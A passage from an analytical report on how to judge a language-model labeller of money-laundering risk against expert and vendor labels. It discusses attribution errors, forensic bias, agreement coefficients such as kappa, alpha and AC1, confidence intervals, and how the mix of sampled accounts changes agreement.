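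Analysts confirmed 89 percent of these alerts, compared with 61 percent under the bank's older rules, even though the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. The confirmation rate measures precision, so it doesn't show how many mules the system missed. The analysts also read the model's explanation before deciding, and a persuasive explanation could raise the rate. Their decisions then become training labels, so the language model could influence the labels even though it doesn't assign them.

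A bank could send only the low-confidence labels to experts if a model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, but there is little evidence on whether it is. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found none that reported how well confidence matched accuracy. The survey excluded about half a dozen papers that used a model only to label data offline, and some of those may report this.

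### What has changed since 2024

In an earlier study of financial documents, *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which labels needed no expert. They took 3,598 passages from company filings and asked how two highlighted items were related, for instance whether a date was when a company was formed. GPT-4 matched the experts on at most 65.4 percent of items. Paid online crowdworkers without financial training matched them on 40.7 percent.

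Aguda and colleagues then ranked the items by a reliability index, which measures how closely several labels for the same item agree and gives partial credit for similar labels. They concluded that models were more reliable than crowdworkers on about 65 percent of the items and that experts should label the rest. However, accuracy dropped among the fifth of items on which the models agreed most, because they often made the same mistake. Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for checking their labels against those of experts.

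Later that year, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, tested GPT-4o on the same dataset. The model scored 67.2 percent, or 72.4 percent when they took the majority of five answers. They concluded that models could not directly replace experts.

Since then, small models have become good enough for some of this work. In the test by Smith and colleagues, a model that an organisation can run itself reached an F1 of 98.2 percent, seven points above the rules. Researchers have also found better ways to help a model than asking it the same question five times. AMLGuard, for example, improved with retrieved examples and feedback. But this progress is clearest on tasks where someone can check the answer.

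Newer models may also recognise laundering better, since several of the 2025 and 2026 papers still tested GPT-4o or models of a similar age. None of these studies can confirm this, because none compares a model's laundering labels with investigators' labels. RiskTagger's test does make that comparison, on 113 accounts.

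## How reliable are the human labels used as the standard?

Nobody has a complete list of money launderers, so anyone testing a labeller has to compare it with an imperfect source, such as a bank's past decisions, a tracing company's database, or the opinion of a few experts, like the two authors who labelled the Bybit accounts for RiskTagger. All of these sources contain errors, and they often undercount launderers because those whom nobody noticed are recorded as clean.

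### Bank decisions

A bank's investigators look only at customers flagged by its monitoring rules, and everyone else counts as clean by default. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers and its rules flag 60 of them. Even if the investigators judge every alert correctly, the bank's records will list those 60 as launderers and the other 40 as clean. A labeller that correctly identified all 100 would be marked wrong on the 40 that the rules missed.

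Rouhollahi notes that launderers soon learn what the rules flag and change their methods, so the records contain too few careful launderers. A labeller that agrees closely with the records may only be good at spotting careless ones. Reviewing more alerts won't reveal this, because the missed launderers never triggered one.

### Names attached to addresses

Cryptocurrency labels often come from companies that sell attributions, which are statements that a particular address belongs to a particular person or service. Researchers also use these attributions. Elliptic2, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions, is named after one such company, Elliptic. *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (Song, Dhraief and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as treating a set of addresses "considered to be controlled by the same entity" as a single unit. Researchers who use the dataset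 accept that grouping along with the labels.

Song and colleagues' detector concentrates on who first sent the money and who finally received it, because these parties strongly indicate whether a chain of transfers is labeled "suspicious". This pattern may reflect how laundering works. But if the labels came from what the company already knew about the same senders and receivers, the detector has partly just learned to reproduce that knowledge.

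The companies themselves say their lists are incomplete. BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) warns that its analysts can't always classify money that flows into an unlabelled service, and that they file a service with several lines of business under the main one. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's year-old estimate of the money flowing to criminal addresses in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, after the company identified many more such addresses. An answer key built from the earlier list, with every unlisted address marked clean, would have been wrong about nearly half of that money.

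Researchers can rarely check these attributions against the truth, but *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compares Chainalysis's attributions with data from three criminal services that the authorities had seized. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives the results for each service.

| Seized service | Addresses that Chainalysis had identified | False positives |
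|---|---|---|
| BestMixer, a mixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market, a darknet market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market, a darknet market | 95% | 0.11% |

When Chainalysis attributed an address to one of these services, it was almost always right. Marrinan explains that the companies set a high bar because the police need evidence that will hold up in court. This caution causes them to miss many addresses. If someone tested a perfect labeller on BestMixer against Chainalysis's list, three in four of its correct flags would count as false alarms.

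Three services are a small sample, and Lubbertsen and colleagues caution against generalising from them. Coverage changed over time, and adding a second company's data showed that the results are hard to extend to other providers. Still, the pattern suggests that anyone building an answer key from this kind of data should use the company's positive labels but not treat a missing label as a negative one.

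Etherscan's public tags label accounts with an incident but don't grade them. Lin and colleagues grade every account tagged for the Bybit hack as High, which is sensible for the thieves' main wallets but is a judgement that Etherscan didn't make.

### Rules for grouping addresses

Much attribution depends on rules of thumb for deciding which addresses have the same owner. The best known is co-spending. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once, and the sender needs the private key, a kind of password, for each one, so the same person or organisation probably controls them all. Software applies this rule to many payments to group addresses into clusters. Once an investigator has identified the owner of one address, the name applies to the whole cluster.

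The rule fails when several people combine their payments into one transaction, a technique called CoinJoin. Software that doesn't recognise a CoinJoin will merge strangers into one cluster, and a criminal's label will wrongly spread to everyone else in it. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) point out that such analysis always carries a risk of false positives.

Co-spending also doesn't work on Ethereum, where each ordinary transaction has only one sending account. The Bybit accounts that RiskTagger graded are on Ethereum, so the strongest evidence for attribution on Bitcoin is of little use in judging the labels in that test.

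Researchers sometimes combine several weak rules into one label, a method called weak supervision. One rule might flag any account that pays a mixer, and another might flag any account that is emptied within an hour. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is, largely from how often the rules agree, and weights their votes by that estimate. This works well if the rules produce different errors. But if two rules both wrongly flag exchanges as launderers, their agreement will lead the model to give them too much weight.

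### United States v. Sterlingov

A US court had to decide whether the attribution of Bitcoin addresses was reliable enough for a criminal trial, even though nobody had measured its error rate. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Two government experts, one from the FBI and one from Chainalysis, used Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor, to identify the mixer's addresses.

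Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, describes the three methods behind Reactor's results. The first is co-spending. The second groups addresses that share a service's technical habits, such as the amount of data in its transactions. The third uses outside information, such as leaked data and court documents, and played only a small part in this case.

The defence called Reactor "junk science". It argued that the methods had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate, so the judge should exclude all evidence that depended on them. This was a serious argument, because the official commentary on the expert-evidence rule says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a method's error rate.

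In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss accepted part of the argument. Some of the methods had not gone through peer review, and Chainalysis did not collect error rates in a central location. He admitted the evidence anyway because he found other good reasons to consider Reactor reliable. Schwinger lists the main ones:

- Both experts had used such software in many investigations and found it highly reliable. One did not know of a single false positive.
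- FBI agents had sent test payments through the mixer and traced five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had identified four of them and left out the fifth, which the court put down to caution.
- Another company's software and the defence's own expert had largely reproduced the results.
- Police forces and businesses rely widely on this kind of tracing.

The defence expert agreed that co-spending was highly reliable but called the second method "error-prone". Moss gave this criticism little weight because the expert's employer was developing a competing version.

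These reasons vary in how well they support the software's accuracy. The strongest is that other analysts reproduced the results, although two programs that use the same heuristic can make the same mistake. The test payments could reveal addresses that Reactor had missed, but they couldn't reveal the false positives that worried the defence, because the five addresses were already known to belong to the mixer. An expert who has never seen a false positive may never have been in a position to find one. Fortune (2024) remarked that some of the reasoning seemed circular, since it treated wide use of the software as evidence that the software works.

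The government's experts also wrote their reports before a detailed written account of Reactor's behavioural methods existed, according to a court ruling quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Chainalysis supplied the account afterwards, at the court's urging.

The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the U.S. Department of Justice later announced a sentence of more than 12 years. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough. The low false-positive rates in the 2025 study *Ghost Clusters* also suggest that Moss was right about Reactor's caution, although Bitcoin Fog was not one of the three services it covered.

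None of this makes such labels good enough for an answer key. Moss had to decide whether the methods were more likely than not to be reliable, and he left the defence free to attack the results in front of the jury. The developer of a system under test usually can't dispute the answer key. The case was about who controlled certain Bitcoin addresses, so it provides no evidence on whether experts can reliably tell a Medium account from a High one.

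### How well tracers agree with each other

Wu and colleagues, who built AMLGuard, measured agreement between their human labelers. They collected 82 thefts, and three of the paper's authors, each with two years of experience in blockchain security research, independently reconstructed the laundering paths. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.932, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three then reviewed their paths together and merged them into one reference path per theft.

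That very high figure shows that tracing is not arbitrary, since three people who start with the same information can arrive at nearly the same path. However, Wu and colleagues chose thefts for which one of five security firms had published a laundering report, and all three annotators used the clues in those reports as a guide. If a report omitted a branch or named the wrong account, all three could easily repeat the error and still agree perfectly.

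Wu and colleagues made a final check with MetaSleuth, a commercial tracing tool from BlockSec, one of the five firms. For some thefts, the check may therefore have compared BlockSec's work with its own tool's output. They acknowledge that manual analysis may have left errors in the dataset and that MetaSleuth can also miss flows.

The task was also easier than RiskTagger's because the annotators only had to decide what belonged on the path, not how risky each account was, and they left out transfers of negligible value, the kind involved in five of the Bybit disagreements. In 66 of the 82 thefts, some of the money went into mixers, where the reference paths stop, so the annotators didn't have to agree about what happened to that money next.

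Wu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, but they had three. They may have averaged kappa across the three pairs or used a version designed for larger groups, but they don't specify. The method probably makes little difference when agreement is this high.

Wu and colleagues' choice of what to count could affect kappa much more. An annotator who puts 50 addresses on a path also rejects all the others nearby. Suppose two annotators choose 50 addresses each and have 45 in common. If we count only the 55 addresses that at least one of them chose, kappa is −0.10, which is worse than chance. If we also count 1,000 nearby addresses that both rejected, kappa rises to about 0.90, even though the paths are the same. Wu and colleagues don't report how many rejected addresses they included, or whether they counted addresses, transfers or whole paths, so their 0.932 is hard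 to compare with other figures.

Wu and colleagues also recruited six outside auditors to investigate two thefts with and without AMLGuard. This could have shown whether people who had not built the dataset would trace the same paths, but Wu and colleagues report only how much time the tool saved. For the theft from the trading service Li.Fi, for instance, it cut the investigation from about 25 minutes to 10.

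Bank investigators decide whether a customer's behaviour is suspicious enough to report. FFIEC describes that decision as inherently subjective, which suggests that two investigators would sometimes disagree about the same alert, but the description doesn't show how often. A bank could estimate this cheaply by having a second investigator review a few hundred old alerts.

### What experiments on forensic examiners have found

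Digital forensics examiners search computers and phones for evidence and, like tracers, decide which parts of a large record matter. *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (Sunde and Dror, 2021) tested whether examiners find the same things and whether background information influences them. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* summarises the experiment.

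In one study, 53 examiners from eight countries received the same evidence file and were told that someone had leaked confidential information. The file contained 11 traces of interest. Some were in emails and chats and others were harder to find, but none were complex. A control group received no other context. The remaining examiners were also given one of three things: strong evidence of guilt (the suspect had confessed), weak evidence of guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute), or an indication of innocence.

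No examiner found all 11 traces, and about a quarter found four or fewer. Those who had reason to think the suspect innocent found the fewest, and those given the weak hint of guilt found the most. Surprisingly, the group told about the confession found about as many traces as the control group. An ambiguous hint may encourage people to keep looking, but this is a guess.

Practicing examiners who had received the same context and identical files didn't agree well either. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient for which 0.80 or more counts as strong and anything under 0.667 as inadequate. The highest scores for the traces were 0.51 in the confession group and 0.44 in the innocence group.

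We shouldn't apply these numbers directly to money laundering, because finding a deleted document is different from grading an account and the 53 people were split into four fairly small groups. But the experiment shows that experts can miss plain evidence and that their expectations affect how much they find. In a laundering case, an expert who stopped looking early would probably give too many accounts a low grade.

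Other kinds of forensic work show similar effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines.

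When a computer search gives fingerprint examiners a ranked list of candidates, they are much more likely to falsely match a print near the top than one near the bottom. An expert who sees that a model has graded an account High runs a similar risk of wrongly accepting that grade.

### When a labeller shares the experts' mistakes

Agreement with experts measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right. Suppose a labeller and a group of experts sort accounts into "laundering" and "clean" and agree on 84.1 percent of them, but the experts are wrong about 10 percent of all the accounts. If the labeller was right wherever the experts were wrong, its true accuracy is 94.1 percent. If it made all the same mistakes as the experts, its true accuracy is only 74.1 percent. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these is closer to the truth.

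If the mistakes were unrelated, the result would be near the top of that range, at about 93 percent. But there are good reasons to expect shared mistakes. RiskTagger looks for the FATF's red flags and starts from security firms' reports, and most investigators know both. A language model may also have been trained on the same reports. If the reports are wrong about an account, the model and the experts may well make the same mistake.

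Some improvements to RiskTagger could raise agreement without making its labels better. If it could look up Etherscan's tags, it would match the High reference labels that came from those tags, whether or not the tags were right. A fair test of the improved system would need reference labels from people who had investigated the tagged accounts independently.

### Labelling twice, blinding and settling disputes

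The standard precaution is for two experts to label every account separately and record their labels before seeing each other's. The rate of agreement between them has to be calculated from these original labels, because after a discussion they will agree on nearly everything. RiskTagger does not give this rate for its two annotators.

Blinding means withholding information that could influence the experts without helping them. It's important not to withhold too much. For forensic work, *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* defines information as relevant to the task if it changes how probable the evidence would be, assuming either that the suspect is the source or that someone else is, and as irrelevant if it changes only how likely the suspect seemed to be the source beforehand.

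By this test, an investigator should know that an address belongs to an exchange, because large payments to and from strangers are normal for an exchange but odd for a private person. The model's grade should stay hidden because it may sway the experts and adds no information about the account, since they can already see every transaction that RiskTagger used.

Some crime laboratories already restrict what their examiners see. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that more context leads to more accurate decisions, and answers it with a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner requires and markedly increases the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection is stronger in money laundering than in fingerprint work, because so much of the context in money laundering cases is relevant.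 That is a reason to choose carefully what to hide from the human experts, and the model's answers are the easiest choice.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements, a step known as adjudication. For the 1,787 transactions that AMLGuard uses as a source of examples, Wu and colleagues had two authors analyse each one independently, and a third joined the discussion when they differed. This is sensible, but it would be safer still for the third person to decide alone first, without knowing who gave which label, because the most senior or confident person can easily win a discussion.

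Adjudicating only the accounts on which the model and the experts disagree saves time but biases the result in the model's favour. The model's agreement rate rises whenever the adjudicator sides with the model and otherwise stays the same, and nobody reviews the accounts that both got wrong. The adjudicator should therefore also review a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disputes so that it isn't obvious which are which.

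Adjudication works well for slips, such as a misread amount or an overlooked transfer, but badly when the category itself is unclear, as with the tiny transfers in the Bybit case or with mixed funds. Suppose an account holds 10 legitimate ether, receives 10 stolen ether, and then pays 10 ether to someone else. Wu and colleagues note that the ledger doesn't show whether the payment contains the stolen ether. One common convention, "poison", treats the whole payment as tainted, while another, "haircut", treats half of it as tainted. Two careful investigators who follow different conventions will always disagree about the recipient, even though neither has made a mistake.

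The team can tell the two problems apart by having each expert relabel some accounts a few weeks later. If the experts often contradict their own earlier labels, they were careless or never had a firm definition. If each expert is consistent but the two still disagree, they are probably using different definitions. The team can then write down a rule for tiny transfers or mixed funds and have both experts relabel the affected accounts.

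Some disagreements will remain even after this, usually because the answer depends on what the account's owner knew or intended. For those accounts, it is better to keep both labels or mark the account as disputed than to adopt a third opinion as the reference label, since the question is still open.

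## What does 84 percent mean after allowing for chance, ordered grades and sample size?

RiskTagger and the experts gave the same grade to 95 of 113 accounts, or 84 percent. Some of those grades would have matched even if RiskTagger had graded at random, and nearly all the disagreements were small. Another sample of 113 accounts would have given a somewhat different figure. Lin and colleagues report only percent agreement and the table of grades, so every other coefficient for RiskTagger below was calculated for this report from that table.

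### Correcting for chance

Suppose RiskTagger had kept its totals (11 High, 14 Medium, 38 Low and 50 None) but assigned the grades at random. The experts graded 46 of the 113 accounts None, so each of RiskTagger's 50 Nones would have had a 46 in 113 chance of matching the experts' grade, and about 20 would have matched by luck. The same calculation works for the other grades.

| Grade | RiskTagger's total | Experts' total | Matches expected by chance | Actual matches |
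|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 17 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Medium | 14 | 12 | 1.49 | 7 |
| Low | 38 | 38 | 12.78 | 33 |
| None | 50 | 46 | 20.35 | 45 |
| Total | 113 | 113 | 36.27 | 95 |

Chance alone would produce about 36 matches, or 32.1 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance a labeller covers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

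For RiskTagger, agreement corrected for chance is (0.841 − 0.321) / (1 − 0.321), or about 0.77. Chance would account for about 36 matching accounts, and RiskTagger achieved 59 of the 77 possible matches beyond that. On a common scale, 0.77 counts as "substantial", although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

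Without the 50 control accounts, kappa would be only 0.65.

Other studies report much bigger gaps between agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as graders. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. A kappa of 0.48 at 85 percent agreement would require chance agreement of 71 percent, which is far too high for labels spread evenly over three options. A more likely cause is that the 85 percent leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has only two possible answers, the average gap was about 10 points. RiskTagger's gap is under 8 points, and both of its figures cover the same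 accounts.

### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. If the experts grade an account High, a labeller loses as much for Medium as for None. Cohen's later version, weighted kappa, uses a penalty that grows with the distance between the grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty / penalty expected by chance)

An error of one, two or three steps adds 1, 2 or 3 penalty points under linear weights, and 1, 4 or 9 under quadratic weights. RiskTagger made 17 one-step errors and one three-step error. Its linear penalty is 20 points, compared with about 121 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.83. Its quadratic penalty is 26 points, compared with 234 expected by chance, which gives 0.89.

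All three kappas are correct, so a paper that reports one needs to state the weights. The higher figures also make RiskTagger look better than it is, because weighted kappa ignores the direction of an error, and 17 of RiskTagger's 18 wrong grades were too low. If errors had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

A labeller with the same number and sizes of errors, but with the one-step errors split almost evenly between too high and too low, would have nearly the same coefficient.

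| | RiskTagger | Imaginary labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| High accounts found | 10 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Accounts graded High | 11 | 17 |

The imaginary labeller's totals match the experts' in every grade, so it gives the right number of High accounts. RiskTagger's High total is about a third too low, yet the coefficients for the two labellers are nearly the same.

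Quadratic weights also put a lot of emphasis on one error, the High grade for Bybit's own exchange address. That error counts for 9 points, while the seven High accounts that RiskTagger graded Medium count for 7 in total. Correcting the exchange address alone would raise the quadratic figure to 0.926, about the same as correcting all seven High accounts (0.925). The seven matter much more for an investigator, and for a search that continues only from High accounts.

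### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each source assigned its labels at random while keeping its own total for each label. Two other common coefficients define chance agreement differently.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from communication research, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance. James calls it versatile because it can handle more than two sources, missing labels and ordered categories, but notes that it is complex to compute and that its interpretation can vary with how the distance between categories is measured. Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together. RiskTagger and the experts gave 226 labels in total, 28 of them High, 26 Medium, 76 Low and 96 None. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would match 32.2 percent of the time. After a small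 correction for sample size, alpha is 0.77, or 0.89 if we treat the grades as evenly spaced and square the distances between them.

Pooling treats the two sources as interchangeable. If one uses High more often than the other, that difference lowers alpha, whereas kappa calculates chance agreement from each source's own label frequencies. The effect is usually small. In a worked example in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, one rater puts 55 of 100 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Kappa is 0.51, and Scott's pi, which is almost the same as alpha, is 0.50.

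Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, assumes that labellers know the answer for most items and guess only on the difficult ones. Only the guesses can produce lucky matches. Since nobody can observe which labels were guesses, Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread across the categories. An even spread could mean a lot of guessing, while a spread concentrated in one category suggests little. The formula for chance agreement is:

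AC1's chance agreement = (1 − the sum of each category's squared share) / (number of categories − 1)

The category shares come from the pooled labels. For RiskTagger, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is (1 − 0.322) / 3, or 22.6 percent. Using this estimate in the kappa formula gives an AC1 of 0.79.

| Coefficient | How lucky matches arise | Chance agreement | RiskTagger's result |
|---|---|---|---|
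| Kappa | Each source assigns its own totals at random | 32.1% | 0.77 |
| Alpha | Both sources draw labels from a common pool | 32.2% | 0.77 |
| AC1 | Sources guess on difficult items only | 22.6% | 0.79 |

The choice hardly matters here because no single grade dominates the sample. It matters a great deal when one does.

### When high agreement goes with low kappa

Adding 900 clean accounts to the invented example from the start, while keeping the model's sensitivity and specificity the same, affects the coefficients very differently.

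| | 20 launderers in 100 accounts | 20 launderers in 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 91% | 94.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance (kappa) | 68.6% | 91.9% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 79% | 23% |

Agreement goes up while kappa falls by half, a pattern statisticians call the prevalence paradox. When almost every account is clean, two sources that usually answer "clean" will agree more than 90 percent of the time by chance. That leaves only about 8 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, which is what kappa measures, and a few errors remove most of it.

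A low kappa despite high percent agreement often reflects a real weakness in the labels rather than a defect in kappa. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of responses to AI incidents into categories. For action by courts and police, they agreed on 97.3 percent of records, with a kappa of 0.91. For protections against conflicts of interest, they agreed on 97.0 percent, but kappa was only 0.17. The difference comes from the records that at least one annotator assigned to the category. Both annotators chose 50 of the 58 such records for courts and police, but only one of the 10 for conflicts of interest.

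Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found the paradox of high agreement and low kappa among models. Three small open models labelled whether chatbots' answers to mental-health questions recommended managing at home, visiting a clinic, or getting a test or referral. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all pairs of models. On the test-or-referral label, the Llama and OLMo models agreed 97.6 percent of the time, yet kappa was 0.000. Nearly every label was "no", and a source that always gives the same answer agrees no more often than chance would predict, even if it is usually right.

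Skewed labels explain only part of the average, though. On the question about managing at home, the same two models agreed only 31 percent of the time because Llama answered "yes" to almost everything. This is ordinary disagreement, which percent agreement shows just as clearly. Liu and colleagues compared models with each other, not with clinicians, and the models were small even for 2025. Their figure of 0.118 is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would agree with a laundering investigator.

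### Should anyone use kappa?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation samples are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to skewed classes.

The theoretical case against kappa concerns its chance term, which multiplies the two sources' shares. The AgreeStat chapter points out that this product is a probability of agreement only if the sources label independently. Two competent labellers looking at the same account don't label independently, because the account's history makes both more likely to give the same answer. The chapter argues that the product then has no particular meaning and that subtracting it can give unpredictable results.

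In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues describe three evaluators who read 57 clinical trials and recorded whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84.2 percent of the trials, which is very close to RiskTagger's agreement figure. Kappa was 0.042, which would suggest that they had hardly agreed, while AC1 was 0.881. The paper recommends using AC1 routinely.

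But their own counts support kappa. The three evaluators chose "community" for four, zero and six trials. All three agreed on 48 trials, and they labeled all of those "individual", since one evaluator never chose "community". Each of the other nine trials received at least one "community" vote, and the totals imply that only one received a second. A kappa near zero fairly describes evaluators who almost never agreed on the rare category, although with so few "community" labels its 95 percent interval runs from −1 to 1.

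Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain why AC1 is so high. With two categories, AC1's estimate of chance agreement equals the rate at which two independent raters who use the categories at the same rates would disagree. This rate falls as one category becomes more dominant, so AC1 rises for the same percent agreement, even though the raters are more likely to agree by chance. In their example, two raters each call 90 percent of items positive and agree on 80 percent, all of them positive, which is the lowest agreement possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

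Vach and Gerke describe the pressure to switch to AC1 as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate use, but object to interpreting its values on kappa's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

The same thing happens with RiskTagger if we reduce its grades to High and not High. Agreement is 92.9 percent and AC1 is 0.91, although the system missed seven of the 17 High accounts. Kappa is lower, at 0.68. Since the rare category is usually the one an investigator wants to find, AC1 is a risky choice for laundering labels.

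Another alternative is PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. With two categories it is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to percent agreement. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) prefers it for a check in which three experts reviewed a language model's annotations. The experts agreed with each other 92.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. The model agreed with the experts more often, 95.7 percent of the time. But the reported figures imply that the experts answered "correct" about 96 percent of the time, so a program that always answered "correct" would have done about as well.

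*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) rejects kappa, alpha and related coefficients for choosing a grader. It argues that they measure whether two annotators are consistent, whereas the user of a grader wants to know whether it is right, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant if the true labels are known. The paper recommends Youden's J or balanced accuracy, which rank graders in the same order. Balanced accuracy is the share of each category that the labeller gets right, averaged across categories. With two categories, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity. RiskTagger's balanced accuracy is 75.5 percent, almost nine points below its percent agreement, because the small High and Medium groups count as much as the large None group.

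One of their examples shows how much the choice can matter. Two graders check 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues call A the better grader. They are right for their purpose, which is to compare how often different AI systems break the rule, because a higher J preserves more of the true difference between systems. Someone who has to investigate every alarm by hand might still prefer B. J also can't replace the other measures, since it stayed at 0.70 in the invented laundering example while precision fell from 79 to 23 percent.

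Their argument against kappa is weaker for laundering labels, because the truth usually isn't known. Kappa treats the model and the experts as two equally fallible sources, which suits labels that are partly opinions. It is still worth calculating if the percentages and counts are reported with it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together, to help distinguish inconsistent labels from skewed ones. The full table of counts, which Lin and colleagues print, is more useful still, because readers can calculate whichever coefficient they want from it.

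### What one coefficient hides, and how much 113 accounts can show

RiskTagger recognised only 10 of the 17 High accounts, but none of its overall coefficients shows this. This is a general problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites research in which a set of labels passed an overall agreement test while claims about individual dimensions failed. RiskTagger's results are easy to separate by grade, and the sample size matters much more once we do.

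A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the rate we would find if we could check every account. If we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good method for percentages, especially in small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of accounts and z is 1.96. For 95 matches out of 113, the formula gives an interval of 76 to 90 percent. The intervals for the separate grades are much wider.

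| Experts' grade | Accounts that RiskTagger graded the same | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 of 17 | 59% | 36–78% |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32–81% |
| Low | 33 of 38 | 87% | 73–94% |
| None | 45 of 46 | 98% | 89–99.6% |
| All | 95 of 113 | 84.1% | 76–90% |

Kappa is similarly uncertain. The standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.048, so the interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.67 to 0.86. If a new labeller reached 88 percent agreement on another 113 accounts, that would not be enough to confidently call it better than RiskTagger.

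These intervals account only for chance in which accounts were sampled, not for mistakes in the experts' labels or changes in the model's answers between runs. They also treat the accounts as independent, although all 113 come from one theft, so they are probably too narrow to predict results for a different theft. Even under these favourable assumptions, the test can't distinguish a labeller that misses about one in five High accounts from one that misses nearly two in three.

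## How should accounts be sampled for validation when laundering is rare?

A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the intervals around RiskTagger's 84.1 percent, but the figure would still describe only that kind of sample. Agreement depends on which accounts the experts check, and laundering is much rarer among ordinary accounts than among those in this test.

### Agreement changes with the mix of accounts

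RiskTagger and the experts gave the same grade to 50 of the 63 accounts it had flagged as risky (79 percent) and to 45 of the 50 controls (90 percent). Lin and colleagues sampled 5 percent of each grade, so the overall agreement rate of 84 percent depends on their dataset's mix of 1,246 flagged accounts and 1,000 controls. With 10,000 controls and the same labeller, the rate would have been about 89 percent, if the extra controls resembled the 50 sampled.

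Sensitivity, by contrast, falls as controls are added, because all five of RiskTagger's misses are among the controls if we count any risk grade as a positive.

| Controls in the dataset | Percent agreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 (the actual number) | 84.1% | 92.5% |
| 10,000 | 88.8% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 89.9% | 11% |

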